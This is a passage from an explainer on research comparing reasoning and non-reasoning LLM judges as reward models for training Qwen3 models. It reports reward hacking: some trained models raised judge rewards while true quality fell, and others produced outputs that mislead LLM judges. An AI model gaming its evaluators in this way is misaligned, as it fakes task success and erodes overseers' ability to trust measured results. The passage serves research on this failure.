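$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

so a prediction that was off by three points still earned 0.89.

On a fixed set of responses, most of the Qwen3 models agreed with gpt-oss-120b clearly more often when they reasoned. After they were trained on its scores, the difference was much smaller, and the reasoning and non-reasoning judges performed fairly similarly. A developer who looked only at this test might have chosen the non-reasoning judge, which takes far less compute to run. The reasoning judges used four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as the training itself.

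Models trained against non-reasoning judges earned steadily higher rewards from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually began to fall. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing better at what the reward is meant to measure. Models trained against reasoning judges reached very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters gave better results than a non-reasoning one with 14 billion.

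However, the reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, while the non-reasoning judges saw only the scores. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without that reasoning to imitate, and found that the advantage depended on it. They describe access to it as essential. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not close the gap. Longer reasoning led to better-scoring models, and reasoning judges also had the advantage when they compared responses in pairs.

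The models trained against reasoning judges got their high scores partly by producing outputs that mislead LLM judges, including gpt-oss-120b and the judge of a public benchmark. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading the outputs after the gold-standard judge had rated them highly. The scores therefore don't show that people would find the responses better.
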